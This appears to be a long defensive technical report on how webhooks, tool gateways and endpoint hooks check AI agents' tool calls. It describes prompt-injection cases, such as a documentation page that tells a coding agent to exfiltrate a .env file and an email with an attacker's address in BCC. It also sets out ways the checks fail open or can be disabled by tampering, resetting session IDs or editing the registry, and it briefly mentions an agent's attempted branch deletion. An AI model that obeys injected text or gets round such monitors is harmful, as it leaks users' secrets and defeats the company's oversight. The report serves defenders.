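### Disconnection and misconfiguration

Any Power Platform administrator can disconnect the service by unticking the box that allows data sharing in the same form, then saving the form. An administrator can also leave the service connected but change the error setting from block to allow, which is harder to notice because the agents behave the same until the service next fails.

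People without that role can weaken the check too. An Entra administrator can delete the application or its credential, and a Defender administrator can change the approved application ID. In CrowdStrike's product, an administrator can select "No Policy, Log Only", which records tool calls without applying any detection rules. The error setting wouldn't help then, because no error has occurred.

The setup test catches a misconfigured Entra application, but somebody could delete the credential months later. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, a companion to *Control 1.8*, explains that if the service rejects a request as unauthorised, Copilot Studio treats it as a failure and applies the error setting. By default, the agents then seem to work normally, but no call gets a verdict. If the company has chosen to block calls on error, requests that need a tool fail and users are likely to complain,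 which makes the broken connection easier to notice.

The guide tells administrators to check the provider's logs for 401 errors, the standard web code for an unauthorised request. These errors may not appear if the credential is missing or wrong. In Microsoft's sample error messages for those cases, Entra refuses to issue a token, so Copilot Studio may have nothing to send to the provider. A 401 is more likely when Entra has issued a valid token but the provider hasn't approved the application.

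Even a routine change can briefly interrupt enforcement. Microsoft says a new application ID can take up to a minute to reach all the portals. If Defender rejected calls during that minute, an environment that fails open would run them unchecked.

If the Microsoft 365 connector is missing, blocking continues without alerts, because Defender's verdict travels in the webhook reply and doesn't need the connector. An empty alert queue can therefore mean three different things:

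| Situation | Does Defender check the calls? |
|---|---|
| Everything works and nobody has attacked | Yes |
| The Microsoft 365 connector is disconnected | Yes |
| The webhook is failing and the error setting is "allow" | No |

### How to notice unchecked calls

The most direct way to find tool calls that ran unchecked is to look in Copilot Studio's records for calls with no matching verdict in the decision service's log.

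A recorded verdict doesn't prove that Copilot Studio applied it. If the service takes 1.2 seconds to block an email, its log shows a block, but the agent may already have sent the email. Even a reply that took 950 milliseconds by the service's clock may have arrived late, because the request and reply also take time to cross the network. The security team should check whether the tool ran, especially when replies are slow. Microsoft doesn't explain how a timeout appears in Copilot Studio's audit records, but the two-second test would show this too.

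An administrator who doesn't know how audit searches work could badly undercount agents' activity. Microsoft records users' conversations with Copilot Studio agents under the label `CopilotInteraction`. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting* warns that a search for `CopilotStudio`, which isn't a valid record type, returns nothing, and that a single search returns at most 5,000 records.

An alarm on the number of incoming requests would catch a complete disconnection sooner. The company in the example makes about 4,000 tool calls an hour, so an hour without requests would be a clear warning. A smaller company whose agents are idle overnight could instead run a regular test in each environment. CrowdStrike tells customers to trigger a tool call after setup and confirm that it appears in the console, and Palo Alto Networks supplies a test phrase that its service always blocks. Repeating such a test every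 day would reveal a broken connection but could easily miss occasional timeouts. If 1% of requests timed out, a company would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a timeout.

It may be hard to find out who changed a setting. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, created a Copilot Studio agent, changed its authentication settings, published it and shared it. Several of these changes produced no audit event, even after 24 hours, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Datadog did not change the connection to a decision service, so a company would need to disconnect the service in a test environment to see what the logs record.

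Someone also needs to check the error setting. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting* reports that Microsoft documents no public API for reading it, and recommends keeping a screenshot as evidence. But Kubernetes users can check their webhook configuration with an automated scanner.

### Is the check tamperproof?

Anderson's second test requires that the programs under control can't alter the mechanism that controls them. An ordinary Copilot Studio agent can't alter its controls. The finance agent, for example, has no tool for changing the settings in Power Platform, so an attacker can't get it to change them by putting instructions in an invoice.

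But if the environment fails open, an attacker can bypass the mechanism without altering it, by making the service too slow to answer. The default setting is therefore a serious weakness under this test. Setting the environment to block instead removes the weakness, provided that the setting does cover timeouts.

Blocking doesn't stop an administrator from disconnecting the service, so the company should give the Power Platform Administrator role to as few people as possible and to no agents. If an IT support agent could use an administrator's account, an attacker might persuade it to disconnect the service that checks its tool calls. Copilot Studio should send the call to disconnect it to the service first, but if the service were down and the environment failed open, the agent could switch off the check permanently.

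## How does checking at a tool gateway differ from a webhook?

A webhook works only if the agent runtime requests a verdict and acts on it. A tool gateway receives the tool call and forwards it only if the policy allows, so enforcement doesn't depend on the runtime doing either. A gateway can also inspect a tool's response before it reaches the model. However, it usually receives less of the conversation than a webhook does, and it can't check calls that bypass it.

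The difference matters most when the runtime has a fault. Copilot Studio's orchestrator both requests the verdict and runs the tool, so a bug that skipped the webhook could let an email go out unchecked. If a gateway holds the only credentials for the email tool, a runtime that skipped the gateway couldn't send the email. But the company has to make sure no other credentials for the tool are left on the agent's server, or the runtime could contact the tool directly.

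### One call through a gateway

An agent that uses MCP sends its requests as JSON-RPC messages, a format in which each message names a method and supplies its inputs. The method `tools/list` asks which tools are available, and `tools/call` runs one. Suppose an employee named John asks a support agent to refund $450 on order 12345:

1. The runtime sends `tools/list`, and the gateway returns the tools that John may use.
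2. The model chooses the refund tool. The runtime sends the gateway a `tools/call` message with the tool's name, the order number, the amount and a token that identifies John.
3. The gateway reads the message and checks it against the policy.
4. If the policy forbids the refund, the gateway returns an error and the refund tool receives nothing. Otherwise, the gateway forwards the call.
5. The tool's response comes back through the gateway, which can check it before the runtime passes it to the model.

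The gateway has to read the message because the web address doesn't identify the tool. Learn Cloud Native (2026) gives the example of an MCP test server with separate tools for repeating text, adding numbers and showing a weather dashboard. All three use the same address, so an ordinary web gateway that checks only addresses and headers can't allow one and refuse another.

Hiding a tool in step 1 also prevents hostile text in the tool's description from influencing the model, because the model never reads it. But a program can still send a `tools/call` message for a hidden tool it already knows about. As Learn Cloud Native explains, the gateway must therefore apply the policy again to each call.

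In the SharePoint scenario, the agent read transactions.pdf before Defender blocked the email. A gateway checking the response in step 5 could have withheld the file's contents from the model. Checking the response can't prevent a refund, because the tool has already paid the money by then. Withholding the confirmation could lead the agent to conclude that the refund had failed and try again.

### What each design sees

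In the email to John Doe, the two designs would have different evidence about the hacker's address in the blind copy field:

| Information | Copilot Studio webhook | Gateway that handles only tool traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request to email the customer | Yes | No |
| The orchestrator's reason for choosing the tool | Usually | No |
| The address that the lookup returned | Usually, with the next call | Yes, as soon as the lookup returns it |
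| Both recipients of the email | Yes | Yes |
| The email tool's response | Only if the agent makes another call | Yes |

Both the webhook service and the gateway could detect that the hacker's address didn't come from the lookup. Only the webhook service could compare the email with the user's request, unless the runtime also sent that request to the gateway.

Some gateways can also carry the traffic between an agent and its model. That traffic would normally include the builder's instructions and the conversation, so a service that inspected it could get more information than Copilot Studio's webhook provides. The service would still have to match each model request with the tool calls that followed.

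### Microsoft's tooling gateway

Microsoft's Agent 365 has its own tooling gateway. Microsoft describes the servers behind it as MCP servers that give agents access to business systems, including Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and Microsoft's business database, Dataverse. Builders can use these servers in Copilot Studio or in agents they write in code.

Trent writes in *Runtime Protection for Agents* that Defender covers the Work IQ servers, which connect agents to Microsoft 365 data, and any custom MCP servers a company registers with Agent 365. Defender checks both the agent's calls and the tools' responses against policies that administrators configure in its portal, and can block risky actions before they finish. Developers don't have to build a separate check into every tool.

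The gateway itself uses a webhook. Microsoft said in its April 2026 preview announcement that near real-time protection uses webhooks to evaluate an agent's actions before they run. Defender therefore makes the decision, and the gateway requests and enforces it. In Copilot Studio's design, the orchestrator does this instead of the gateway.

The announcement doesn't describe the contents of the webhook request, its time limit or what happens if Defender doesn't respond. Copilot Studio's one-second limit and error setting may not apply here. Defender inspects user prompts for agents in Agent 365, but the gateway may not include those prompts when it requests a verdict.

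The gateway can check only the tools registered with it. Trent tells administrators to confirm that their agents and MCP servers are registered and visible in Agent 365 before configuring the protection. Suppose the SharePoint agent opens transactions.pdf through Work IQ but sends email through a connector that its builder added separately. The gateway would check the file access but not the email. If the agent ran in Copilot Studio and the company had also connected the webhook there, the orchestrator would still submit the email for a verdict.

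An agent can also appear in Agent 365 without having its calls blocked. Devicebase's *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026) reproduces a release note saying that agents built with the Agent 365 software development kit get threat detection, alerts and investigation tools, while agents that connect through the tooling gateway have actions blocked before they run. A security team that receives alerts about an agent could easily make the mistake of assuming that Defender can block its actions.

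Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* says administrators also have a simpler control: they can allow or block whole servers, although this option may not be available in every region. It also says that Defender's advanced hunting shows which tools agents called, with what inputs and results. A company could use these records to look for tools that bypass the gateway. For example, if an agent regularly sends email but no email calls appear, its email tool may be bypassing it.

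### Amazon's gateway: running the customer's own code

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents. Customers can control calls at the gateway with interceptors, which run the customer's own code, or with Policy, which checks calls against written rules.

An interceptor is a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes two types. One runs before the gateway contacts the tool. It receives the tool call and can change it or return a response in the tool's place. The other runs before the gateway returns the response. It receives both the call and the response, and can change the response.

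An interceptor could delete hacker@evil.com from the email's recipients and let the message to John Doe go out, which Copilot Studio's webhook doesn't allow. In the terms of the earlier section on enforceable rules, an interceptor can edit an action as well as suppress it. But the runtime's record would still contain the original call with both addresses, so the company should log the changed version too. Otherwise, an investigator might think the hacker had received the email.

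AWS doesn't specify in its description of interceptors whether they run before or after Policy, so a customer who uses both should also test the order. If an interceptor changed a refund from $450 to $4,500 after Policy approved it, the approval would apply to the wrong amount.

Response checks have gaps when streaming is on, which lets a tool send its output in pieces. The gateway still runs the response interceptor on tool results and on questions from the server, but it forwards progress updates and log messages unchecked. A hostile server could put instructions in a log message, and they would reach the model if the runtime passed them on.

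When the target is an ordinary web service or a model instead of an MCP server, a large response may exceed Lambda's 6 MB limit and cause an error. AWS suggests avoiding this by leaving the response body out of what the interceptor receives. The interceptor can then examine only details such as the status code and headers, and the body goes back unchecked.

### Amazon's gateway: a Cedar rule

Policy uses Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. The following rule, adapted from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, lets John issue refunds below $500:

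```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"REFUND-GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John"
};
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool and the resource is the gateway. The gateway's identifier would replace the capitalised placeholder. The conditions after `when` check the amount and the caller's username.

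AWS shows how the gateway prepares a $450 refund for this kind of rule. It takes the user's ID from the login token, the action from the tool's name, and the order number and amount from the tool's inputs. Other details in the token, such as the user's role, become tags. Cedar then compares all of this with the rules:

| Request | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| John refunds $450 | Every part of the rule matches | Allow |
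| John refunds $500 | The amount isn't below 500 | Deny |
| Another employee refunds $450 | The username doesn't match | Deny |
| John calls a different tool | No rule permits it | Deny |
| John refunds $450, but a second rule forbids refunds on that order | A matching `forbid` overrides any `permit` | Deny |

Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. If a company connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool. Under a system that allows everything except listed actions, the agent would be able to use it.

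The rule in the second row should use `<=` instead of `<`, because AWS's own requirement for the example limits refunds to "$500 or less". Policy can write rules from instructions in English, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says it uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Both versions of the refund rule are reasonable on their own, so a general check might not detect that the company had asked for the other one, and a person should test the boundary values.

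The tool's name is another likely source of mistakes. Some AWS examples put two underscores between `RefundTool` and `process_refund`, whereas AWS's *Schema constraints* uses three. AgentCore generates a list of valid names from the gateway's tools and validates rules against it, which should catch a wrong name. If the customer ignored the validation findings, a `permit` with the wrong name would block legitimate refunds, and a `forbid` would be worse because it would never apply.

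Even a correct Cedar rule can check only the caller's identity and the inputs to the current call. If a hostile email caused John's agent to refund $450 on the attacker's order, the rule would allow the refund. It would also allow a hundred separate $450 refunds, because ordinary Cedar rules don't keep a record of earlier calls.

In June 2026, AWS enabled Policy to check both inputs and outputs with Guardrails, the company's filters for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A rule can then block a call if, for example, a filter's confidence score exceeds 0.7. AWS's announcement gives no error rates.

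Policy has an audit mode, which AWS calls `LOG_ONLY`. Customers can also apply it to a single rule, so they could test a new injection filter while still enforcing the refund limit.

AWS documents that a tool call is blocked when Policy can't evaluate the rules. The gateway needs three permissions to use Policy, and AWS warns that without them it denies every tool call, even if a rule permits it, so missing permissions are hard to overlook. AWS's *Errors* lists different status codes for a denial (403) and an internal error (500), which should help a company tell a working rule from a broken check. It doesn't give a time limit for evaluating a rule.

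### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Policy also supports Dogwood, a language that adds session history to Cedar. Dogwood can enforce memory rules such as the ban on outside email after an agent has read a salary file. The gateway records each call and its result, so Dogwood doesn't need the runtime to resend earlier outputs, whereas a Copilot Studio decision service does.

One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a money transfer only if an account lookup returned the same account number within the past hour:

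| What the agent does | Decision |
|---|---|
| Transfers money without a lookup | Deny |
| Looks up an account, then transfers money to it | Allow |
| Looks up one account, then transfers money to another | Deny |

The same kind of rule would work for the email to John Doe if it covered the blind copy field as well as the main recipient field.

These rules can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ (2026) describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 before any finishes. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is zero at each check and all three are allowed, whereas adding up requests would block the third.

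The salary rule has a similar problem. AgentCore records a tool's response shortly after the call finishes, so a rule that checks for a completed file access might miss one that has just ended. Checking for the request to open the file would be safer.

The history also depends on a session ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies this ID and that a new session starts with an empty history. An agent that had reached its transfer limit could therefore start again if it could change the ID. In many agents, fixed code will set the ID, so an injected instruction won't be able to change it, but an agent that can run its own code might be able to. AWS warns that a session limit isn't a security control against a determined caller.

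When any history-based rule is in force, the gateway rejects requests that the runtime sends without the ID. Changing one of these rules also ends the current sessions. The agent must then start a new session with an empty history, even though the salary file may still be in the model's context. To keep the ban effective, a company should clear that context before the agent continues. Rules can use only the last 24 hours of history, so they don't take account of earlier steps in a longer job.

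Dogwood also makes policies harder to verify. According to InfoQ, AWS's automated reasoning tools can analyse ordinary Cedar rules but not conditions about earlier calls. These conditions let rules catch a harmful sequence of calls, but the company loses some of its ability to analyse the mechanism, which Anderson's third test requires.

### Google's gateway

Google Cloud's Agent Gateway can check traffic from users to agents and from agents to tools. For traffic to tools, Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* describes the gateway as an outbound proxy, a server that receives an agent's requests and decides whether to send them on. Google recommends registering every tool and service, testing the policies in dry-run mode, then switching on enforcement to block unauthorised traffic. This is a stricter starting point than Microsoft's tooling gateway if the company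 has routed all the agent's outbound traffic through the proxy.

In Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, a simple rule lets an agent call the tools `get_weather` and `get_location` and no others. For harder decisions, the gateway can delegate to another service. Google's options include Identity-Aware Proxy, which checks access permissions, and Model Armor, which checks content. A company can also connect a service it wrote, which can inspect, change or block requests and responses.

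Every example of such a connection gives the service one second to answer, the same limit as in Copilot Studio. But the examples set `failOpen` to `false`, so a failed check should stop the request.

Copying the examples could still leave some traffic unchecked. One of them sends traffic to Model Armor only if its content type is exactly `application/json` or begins with `text/`. Read literally, that rule would skip a request labelled `application/json; charset=utf-8`, a common label for the same data type. A company should test this by sending such a request through its own gateway.

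Google Cloud tells customers to keep a custom decision service inside their private network because the gateway doesn't validate the service's certificate, which would normally prove that the gateway had reached the right server. Although the connection is encrypted, an attacker who could redirect it might supply false approvals.

If several custom policies of the same type apply, Google doesn't guarantee the order in which they run. A company that wanted to remove salaries from a request before sending it to an outside vendor couldn't rely on a separate policy for each step. It would need one service that removed the salaries and then contacted the vendor.

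### The systems compared

"Unknown" means that the documentation discussed here doesn't settle the question.

| System | Enforcement point | Data available to the check | Checks tool responses? | Can alter inputs? | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio webhook | Orchestrator | Proposed call, user's message and usually recent chat and tool outputs | Only earlier responses, when the agent makes another call | No | Allows by default; administrators can choose to block, but timeouts need testing |
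| Agent 365 tooling gateway with Defender | Gateway | Tool calls and responses; access to the conversation unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AgentCore interceptors, for MCP tools | Gateway | Tool call and response; request headers if the customer turns them on | Yes, except progress updates and log messages during streaming | Yes | Unknown |
| AgentCore Policy | Gateway | Caller's identity and tool inputs; session history with Dogwood | Yes, with Guardrails | No | Blocks if the gateway lacks the required permissions; timeouts unknown |
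| Google Agent Gateway | Gateway | Request headers and MCP tool names; full requests and responses with content checks | Yes, with content checks | Yes, with a custom service | Depends on `failOpen`; Google's examples block |

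## What do endpoint-defence products check on a user's machine?

An endpoint-defence product can inspect a user's prompts to a coding agent, each tool call before it runs and each result that a tool returns. It usually gets this information through hooks that the agent's maker must provide. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint uses hooks to block supported agents on Windows, and CrowdStrike sells a similar check for Claude Code. Both companies can also inspect some agents' network traffic. Defender can find many more kinds of agent than it can stop.

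### A command without its reason

A coding agent such as Claude Code runs as an ordinary program on a developer's computer, although the model it uses is usually in the cloud. The agent carries out tool calls on that computer with the developer's privileges. If the developer can read a file of passwords, delete a project or log in to a company server, so can the agent. A local command doesn't have to pass through Copilot Studio's orchestrator or a tool gateway, so neither can block it.

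Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent runtime, takes in untrusted text and has limited built-in security controls.

Most companies already have security software on their laptops. Antivirus software looks for malicious files and suspicious program behaviour. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records processes, file activity and network connections so that analysts can investigate an attack. If a coding agent uploads a file with `curl`, a common data-transfer program, EDR can record that the agent started `curl` and which server `curl` contacted, but not whether the instruction to upload the file came from the developer or a web page.

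The practitioner pisinger, in *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, explains why this is hard for older tools. The agent and `curl` are both approved programs, so there may be no malware to find, and EDR often sees an action only after the agent has decided to take it. A hook supplies the missing text earlier:

| Software | What it sees | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Malicious files and suspicious program behaviour | The prompt or injected instruction behind an action |
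| EDR | Processes, command lines, files and connections | Usually the same, although it has a fuller record of what happened |
| Hook-based check | The user's prompt, the proposed tool call and the tool's response | Anything the agent doesn't pass to its hooks |

Companies still need older tools such as antivirus software. If an agent downloads malware, antivirus software should catch the file even if the hook-based check approved the download.

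### A documentation page and a .env file

In an example from Microsoft, a coding agent fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. The page contains hidden instructions to read the local `.env` file and post its contents to an outside address. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in such files.

Defender's runtime protection inspects the agent at three kinds of hook: when the user submits a prompt, before a tool call and after the tool's response. In the example, it catches the attack after the response to the first tool call. The last two rows below show what would probably follow if it missed the hidden text:

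| Hook | What Defender receives | Evidence of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The developer's question | None |
| Before a tool call | The request to fetch the page | None |
| After the tool's response | The page, including its hidden text | The injected instruction |
| Before a tool call | The request to read `.env` | Weak, because ordinary work may need this file |
| Before a tool call | The request to post the contents to an outside address | Strong, if Defender recognises what is leaving |

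Catching the instruction in the page keeps the agent from opening the `.env` file, whereas in the SharePoint scenario the agent had already read transactions.pdf when Defender acted. Unlike Copilot Studio's webhook, the laptop hook delivers a tool's response as soon as the tool finishes.

But if one command both read the `.env` file and uploaded it, Defender would have to block the command before it ran, because the file would already have been uploaded by the time Defender checked the response.

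It is less clear what Defender does about a harmful action that no attacker requested. Microsoft says runtime protection helps detect "prompt injection and dangerous actions", but it describes the scans as looking for prompt injection, and the alert is named after prompt injection too. A scan for injected text wouldn't catch a mistake like the attempted branch deletion in Anthropic's log.

Microsoft doesn't publish a detection rate for these scans, and outside tests add little. pisinger examined how Defender connects to the agents but didn't trigger a block. The consultant Appel triggered one in *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* by typing a prompt into Claude Code that told it to ignore its safety guidelines, followed by a long fixed code. Claude Code reported that Defender had blocked the request.

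The code suggests that Defender treats this prompt as a test signal, so the result shows that the connection works but not how well Defender detects new attacks. The test also covers only the hook for user prompts. To test the hook involved in the `.env` example, a company could plant a harmless injection in a web page and ask the agent to read it.

### From recording to blocking

An administrator can set runtime protection to one of three modes:

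- In **block** mode, Defender stops the action and notifies the user, both in the agent and through a Windows notification.
- In **audit** mode, Defender records the detection and lets the action continue.
- In **disabled** mode, Defender doesn't inspect the agent.

PowerShell, the Windows tool for running administrative commands, displays the current mode as a number. According to pisinger, 0 means disabled, 1 means block and 2 means audit. An administrator who assumes that a higher number means stricter protection could leave a laptop in audit mode by mistake.

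Both active modes raise an alert with the same name, "Suspicious AI prompt injection", but a security team can tell from its severity whether Defender stopped anything. Microsoft marks audit alerts as informational and gives blocked actions a severity from low to critical. The team can then examine the processes the agent started and other activity on the device around the same time.

Microsoft recommends introducing the protection in four stages:

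1. Turn on audit mode for a few devices whose users actually work with supported agents.
2. Review the alerts for one to two weeks and send any false alarms to Microsoft.
3. Extend audit mode to more devices.
4. Switch to block mode for groups whose alerts have proved accurate.

A small group may face no attacks in two weeks, so the company should also plant test attacks to find out what Defender misses.

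The settings also need protection from the agent. A coding agent could follow an injected instruction to run the single PowerShell command that disables the check. That command requires administrator rights, which many users don't have, and Defender's tamper protection also prevents unauthorised changes to the setting.

There may be a second way to disable the check. pisinger found that the instructions connecting Copilot and Claude to Defender are stored in separate entries in the Windows registry, the system's database of settings. Microsoft says tamper protection covers the runtime protection setting, but doesn't mention these entries. A company that lets developers run agents with administrator rights should test whether those agents can alter the entries.

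### Finding 60 kinds of agent and stopping fewer

Runtime protection began as a preview in June 2026 for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's coding assistant. Microsoft's *defender news*, a collection of its security blog posts, covers two later changes. In August, Microsoft announced support for more agents and stopped requiring devices to use test versions of Defender's updates. At its Ignite conference in November, it announced general availability on Windows.

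By then, Defender had two ways to inspect agents:

| Method | Supported agents |
|---|---|
| Hooks | Claude Code, its extension for the VS Code editor and the Code mode of Claude Desktop; GitHub Copilot's command-line version, app and VS Code extension |
| Network inspection | OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop |

This table follows Appel's lists. They leave out Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, although Microsoft announced hook-based support for it in August. A company that uses Codex should run its own test before relying on the protection.

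Defender uses network inspection for agents that don't offer suitable hooks. It scans the traffic between the agent and the model service for injected instructions. If OpenClaw fetched the documentation page from the `.env` example, its next request to the model would normally contain the hidden text, and Defender could find it there.

Appel says this method doesn't work for agents that use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate from a server and refuse connections that other software has intercepted. It also doesn't support HTTP/3, a newer way of carrying web traffic. The method covers agents that use well-known model services, so an agent whose model runs entirely on the laptop may produce no traffic for Defender to inspect.

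Microsoft's Intune has a ready-made profile for runtime protection, but Appel found that it turns on only the hook-based check and that network inspection requires a separate script. A company that used only the profile would leave OpenClaw unchecked, even though Microsoft lists it as supported.

Discovery has grown much faster than runtime protection. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) introduced both features for Microsoft on 2 June, when Defender could find more than 20 types of local agent. By the end of June, Microsoft (2026) counted more than 25 types, including tool servers as well as agents, on Windows and macOS. In October, Help Net Security reported that Microsoft was adding 35 types, for a total of 60.

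Those 60 are types of agent, not separate installations. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If a developer uses Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory lists it once, so the security team can't use the inventory to find out how many sessions are running.

The inventory can still show a security team what an agent could reach and whether it approves its own actions automatically. Shteinberg shows a copy of ChatGPT Desktop on a device whose user has an Amazon cloud account, through which the agent could reach stored files, servers and an encryption key. The team could use this information to reduce the user's access or ask the user to change the approval setting.

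But Defender can't always hold the tool calls of an agent it has found. Discovery covers Cursor, Windsurf and Gemini CLI, for example, but none of these coding tools is on Appel's lists for runtime protection. Defender can also find agents on a Mac, while runtime protection is generally available only on Windows.

Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that both features require the more expensive Plan 2 licence for Defender for Endpoint, or a package that includes it, and that customers who use another company's EDR product can't use them. Appel adds that Defender's antivirus component must be in active mode.

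### CrowdStrike's check for Claude Code

CrowdStrike's AIDR, which also connects to Copilot Studio, has supported Claude Code since July 2026. *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) claims that AIDR catches prompts containing secrets before they reach Claude and stops dangerous tool calls before they run. The company gives no error rates for either claim.

A customer connects the product by adding a block of text to Claude Code's settings. Claude Code then sends each prompt, proposed tool call and tool response from the user's laptop to CrowdStrike's cloud, where AIDR returns a decision. If the agent has a good reason to read the `.env` file, the file's contents can go to CrowdStrike as a tool response. As with Copilot Studio, logging only metadata doesn't prevent this.

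CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* lists what AIDR can do at each hook:

| Hook | Can block | Can change the content |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Yes | No |
| Before a tool call | Yes | Yes |
| After a tool's response | Yes | Yes |

Unlike Copilot Studio's webhook, AIDR can change content, which would be useful when an agent needs the `.env` file for its work. A company could have AIDR replace the passwords in the tool's response so that the agent could read the names of the settings but not their secret values.

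AIDR gets less information than the Copilot Studio webhook about why the agent chose an action. Claude Code's hooks don't pass on the model's reasoning, its answers, the builder's instructions or the context of subagents. AIDR receives the user's prompt and the tool calls, and can link them by session ID.

Customers can use AIDR alongside other hooks, which Claude Code runs in parallel. This is easier than in Copilot Studio, which accepts only one service address. However, hooks don't receive each other's results, so if one removes a password from a tool's response, another may still receive and log the original.

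Who can remove the check depends on where a company puts the settings. An ordinary developer can edit personal or project settings. CrowdStrike recommends that companies use the machine-wide managed settings, which it says only an administrator can override.

Managed settings alone may not be enough to enforce the check. CrowdStrike's sample configuration reads the access token from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Users can normally change these values for programs they start themselves. If a developer removed the token, the hook would remain in place, but CrowdStrike's server would reject its requests with a 401 error. Claude Code displays such errors in the session, but CrowdStrike doesn't explain whether the tool call then goes ahead. Customers should test this before treating the check as mandatory.

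The username in AIDR's logs also comes from an environment variable, so a developer could change it to make an action appear to come from a colleague. Investigators should confirm the user's identity from another source, such as the laptop's login records.

CrowdStrike also has a network inspection feature that covers agents including Claude Code and Codex. CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* describes it as report-only, so it can record a suspicious prompt to Codex but can't stop it. The feature works only on Windows and skips anything larger than 1 MiB, or about a million characters of English text. A long coding session could approach that limit because an agent normally resends much of the earlier conversation with each request.

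### What depends on the agent's maker

Defender and AIDR can use a hook to block a tool call only if the agent calls the hook and obeys the answer. Claude Code therefore has the same role as Copilot Studio's orchestrator. If an agent's maker offers no hooks, or removes one in an update, the security product can't check tool calls this way.

A smaller change could affect only some calls. CrowdStrike tells customers that a 400 error can mean Claude Code has sent content in a format AIDR doesn't support. Its sample error involves the response from one MCP tool. Checks on other tools might still work, so a successful test with one tool doesn't prove that all of them are covered.

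The agent's maker also decides which settings take priority. Nightfall, another security vendor with hooks for Claude Code, found that settings from Anthropic's admin console or a device-management profile can override the whole directory that holds its hooks. None of the hooks then load, and no events reach Nightfall's console. An IT team could cause this by changing an unrelated Claude Code setting.

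Nightfall says Anthropic doesn't document the order of priority. Nightfall worked out the behaviour by testing one version of Claude Code on a Mac, and it tells customers to check again after major upgrades. The same problem might affect a company that runs Defender and a second vendor's product on Windows, because Defender stores its Claude hooks in the registry while the other product might use a settings file. Such a company should confirm that both products receive the same test call.

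Failures can also be silent. On pisinger's machine, each Copilot hook looked for Defender's scanning program and ran it with a 12-second time limit. If the program was missing, the command ended without doing anything, so Copilot would receive no instruction to block and would presumably continue. pisinger doesn't report what Copilot does when the scan exceeds that limit, so a company has to test that too.

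Network inspection depends less on cooperation from an agent's maker, but the maker could still defeat it with certificate pinning. CrowdStrike says in *AIDR* that it will instead use its existing sensor, which runs in the operating system's kernel, to identify and monitor agents without help from their makers. A sensor at that level could detect the upload of a `.env` file even if the agent had no hooks, but it would still need the agent's text to determine whether the developer or a web page had asked for the upload.

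## Which agent actions reach no check?

An action goes unchecked if it takes a route that has no enforcement point. In Copilot Studio, no action is checked if the agent is an older "classic" agent or if nobody has set up the check in its environment. An agent that can run programs on a computer has many more unchecked routes. In one test, eight of 15 actions took effect unchecked even though the agent had both a permission system and a tool gateway. Companies can limit the damage from unchecked actions by restricting the agent's network access, file access and permissions.

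Anderson's first test requires that the system always invoke the mechanism. For agents, the matching measure is coverage, the share of possible actions that pass through an enforcement point, whether they are allowed or blocked. A call that Copilot Studio releases after a timeout still counts as covered, because the orchestrator held it and requested a verdict. A stricter error setting doesn't affect actions on uncovered routes, because they never trigger a request for a verdict.

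### Copilot Studio agents outside the check

Copilot Studio calls the outside service only for agents that use generative orchestration, in which a model plans the steps. Microsoft says Copilot Studio skips the service for classic agents, which follow conversation flows that a builder scripted.

Classic agents are harder to hijack, because injected text can't add a step to a script. But a scripted flow can still email a customer or change a record, perhaps using text the user typed. If a company uses its decision service to block all messages to evil.com, that rule won't apply to its classic agents.

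Suppose a company has 200 Copilot Studio agents. Of these, 150 are in environments with the check, and 30 of those 150 are classic agents. The check can then apply to only 120 agents, or 60%. The other 80 never contact the decision service and so don't appear in its log, which means the company needs a list of its agents from another source. *Control 1.8* warns that Defender's agent inventory has required Agent 365 since July 2026.

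Even for a covered agent, one check may cover several actions. Microsoft warns that some agents contact web addresses directly through HTTP actions instead of using secured connectors, which are packaged links to business systems. It thinks builders do this unintentionally, for example by copying a sample request. If the HTTP action is a step inside a topic, the orchestrator would probably send the service a single request to approve the whole topic. The service could then approve a topic called "Check order status" without receiving the address it contacts.

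### Fifteen routes from a decision to an effect

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, made the most systematic attempt to find out which actions a control can check. They listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight places to put a control. They then worked out which routes cross each place:

| Placement | Routes it always checks |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway for web tool servers | 1 |
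| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 |
| Gateway for web and local tool servers, with direct network connections blocked | 3 |
| The agent runtime's own permission system | 5 |
| Permission system plus a gateway for web tool servers | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the runtime | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 |

The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network, so more of their activity is visible there than anywhere else.

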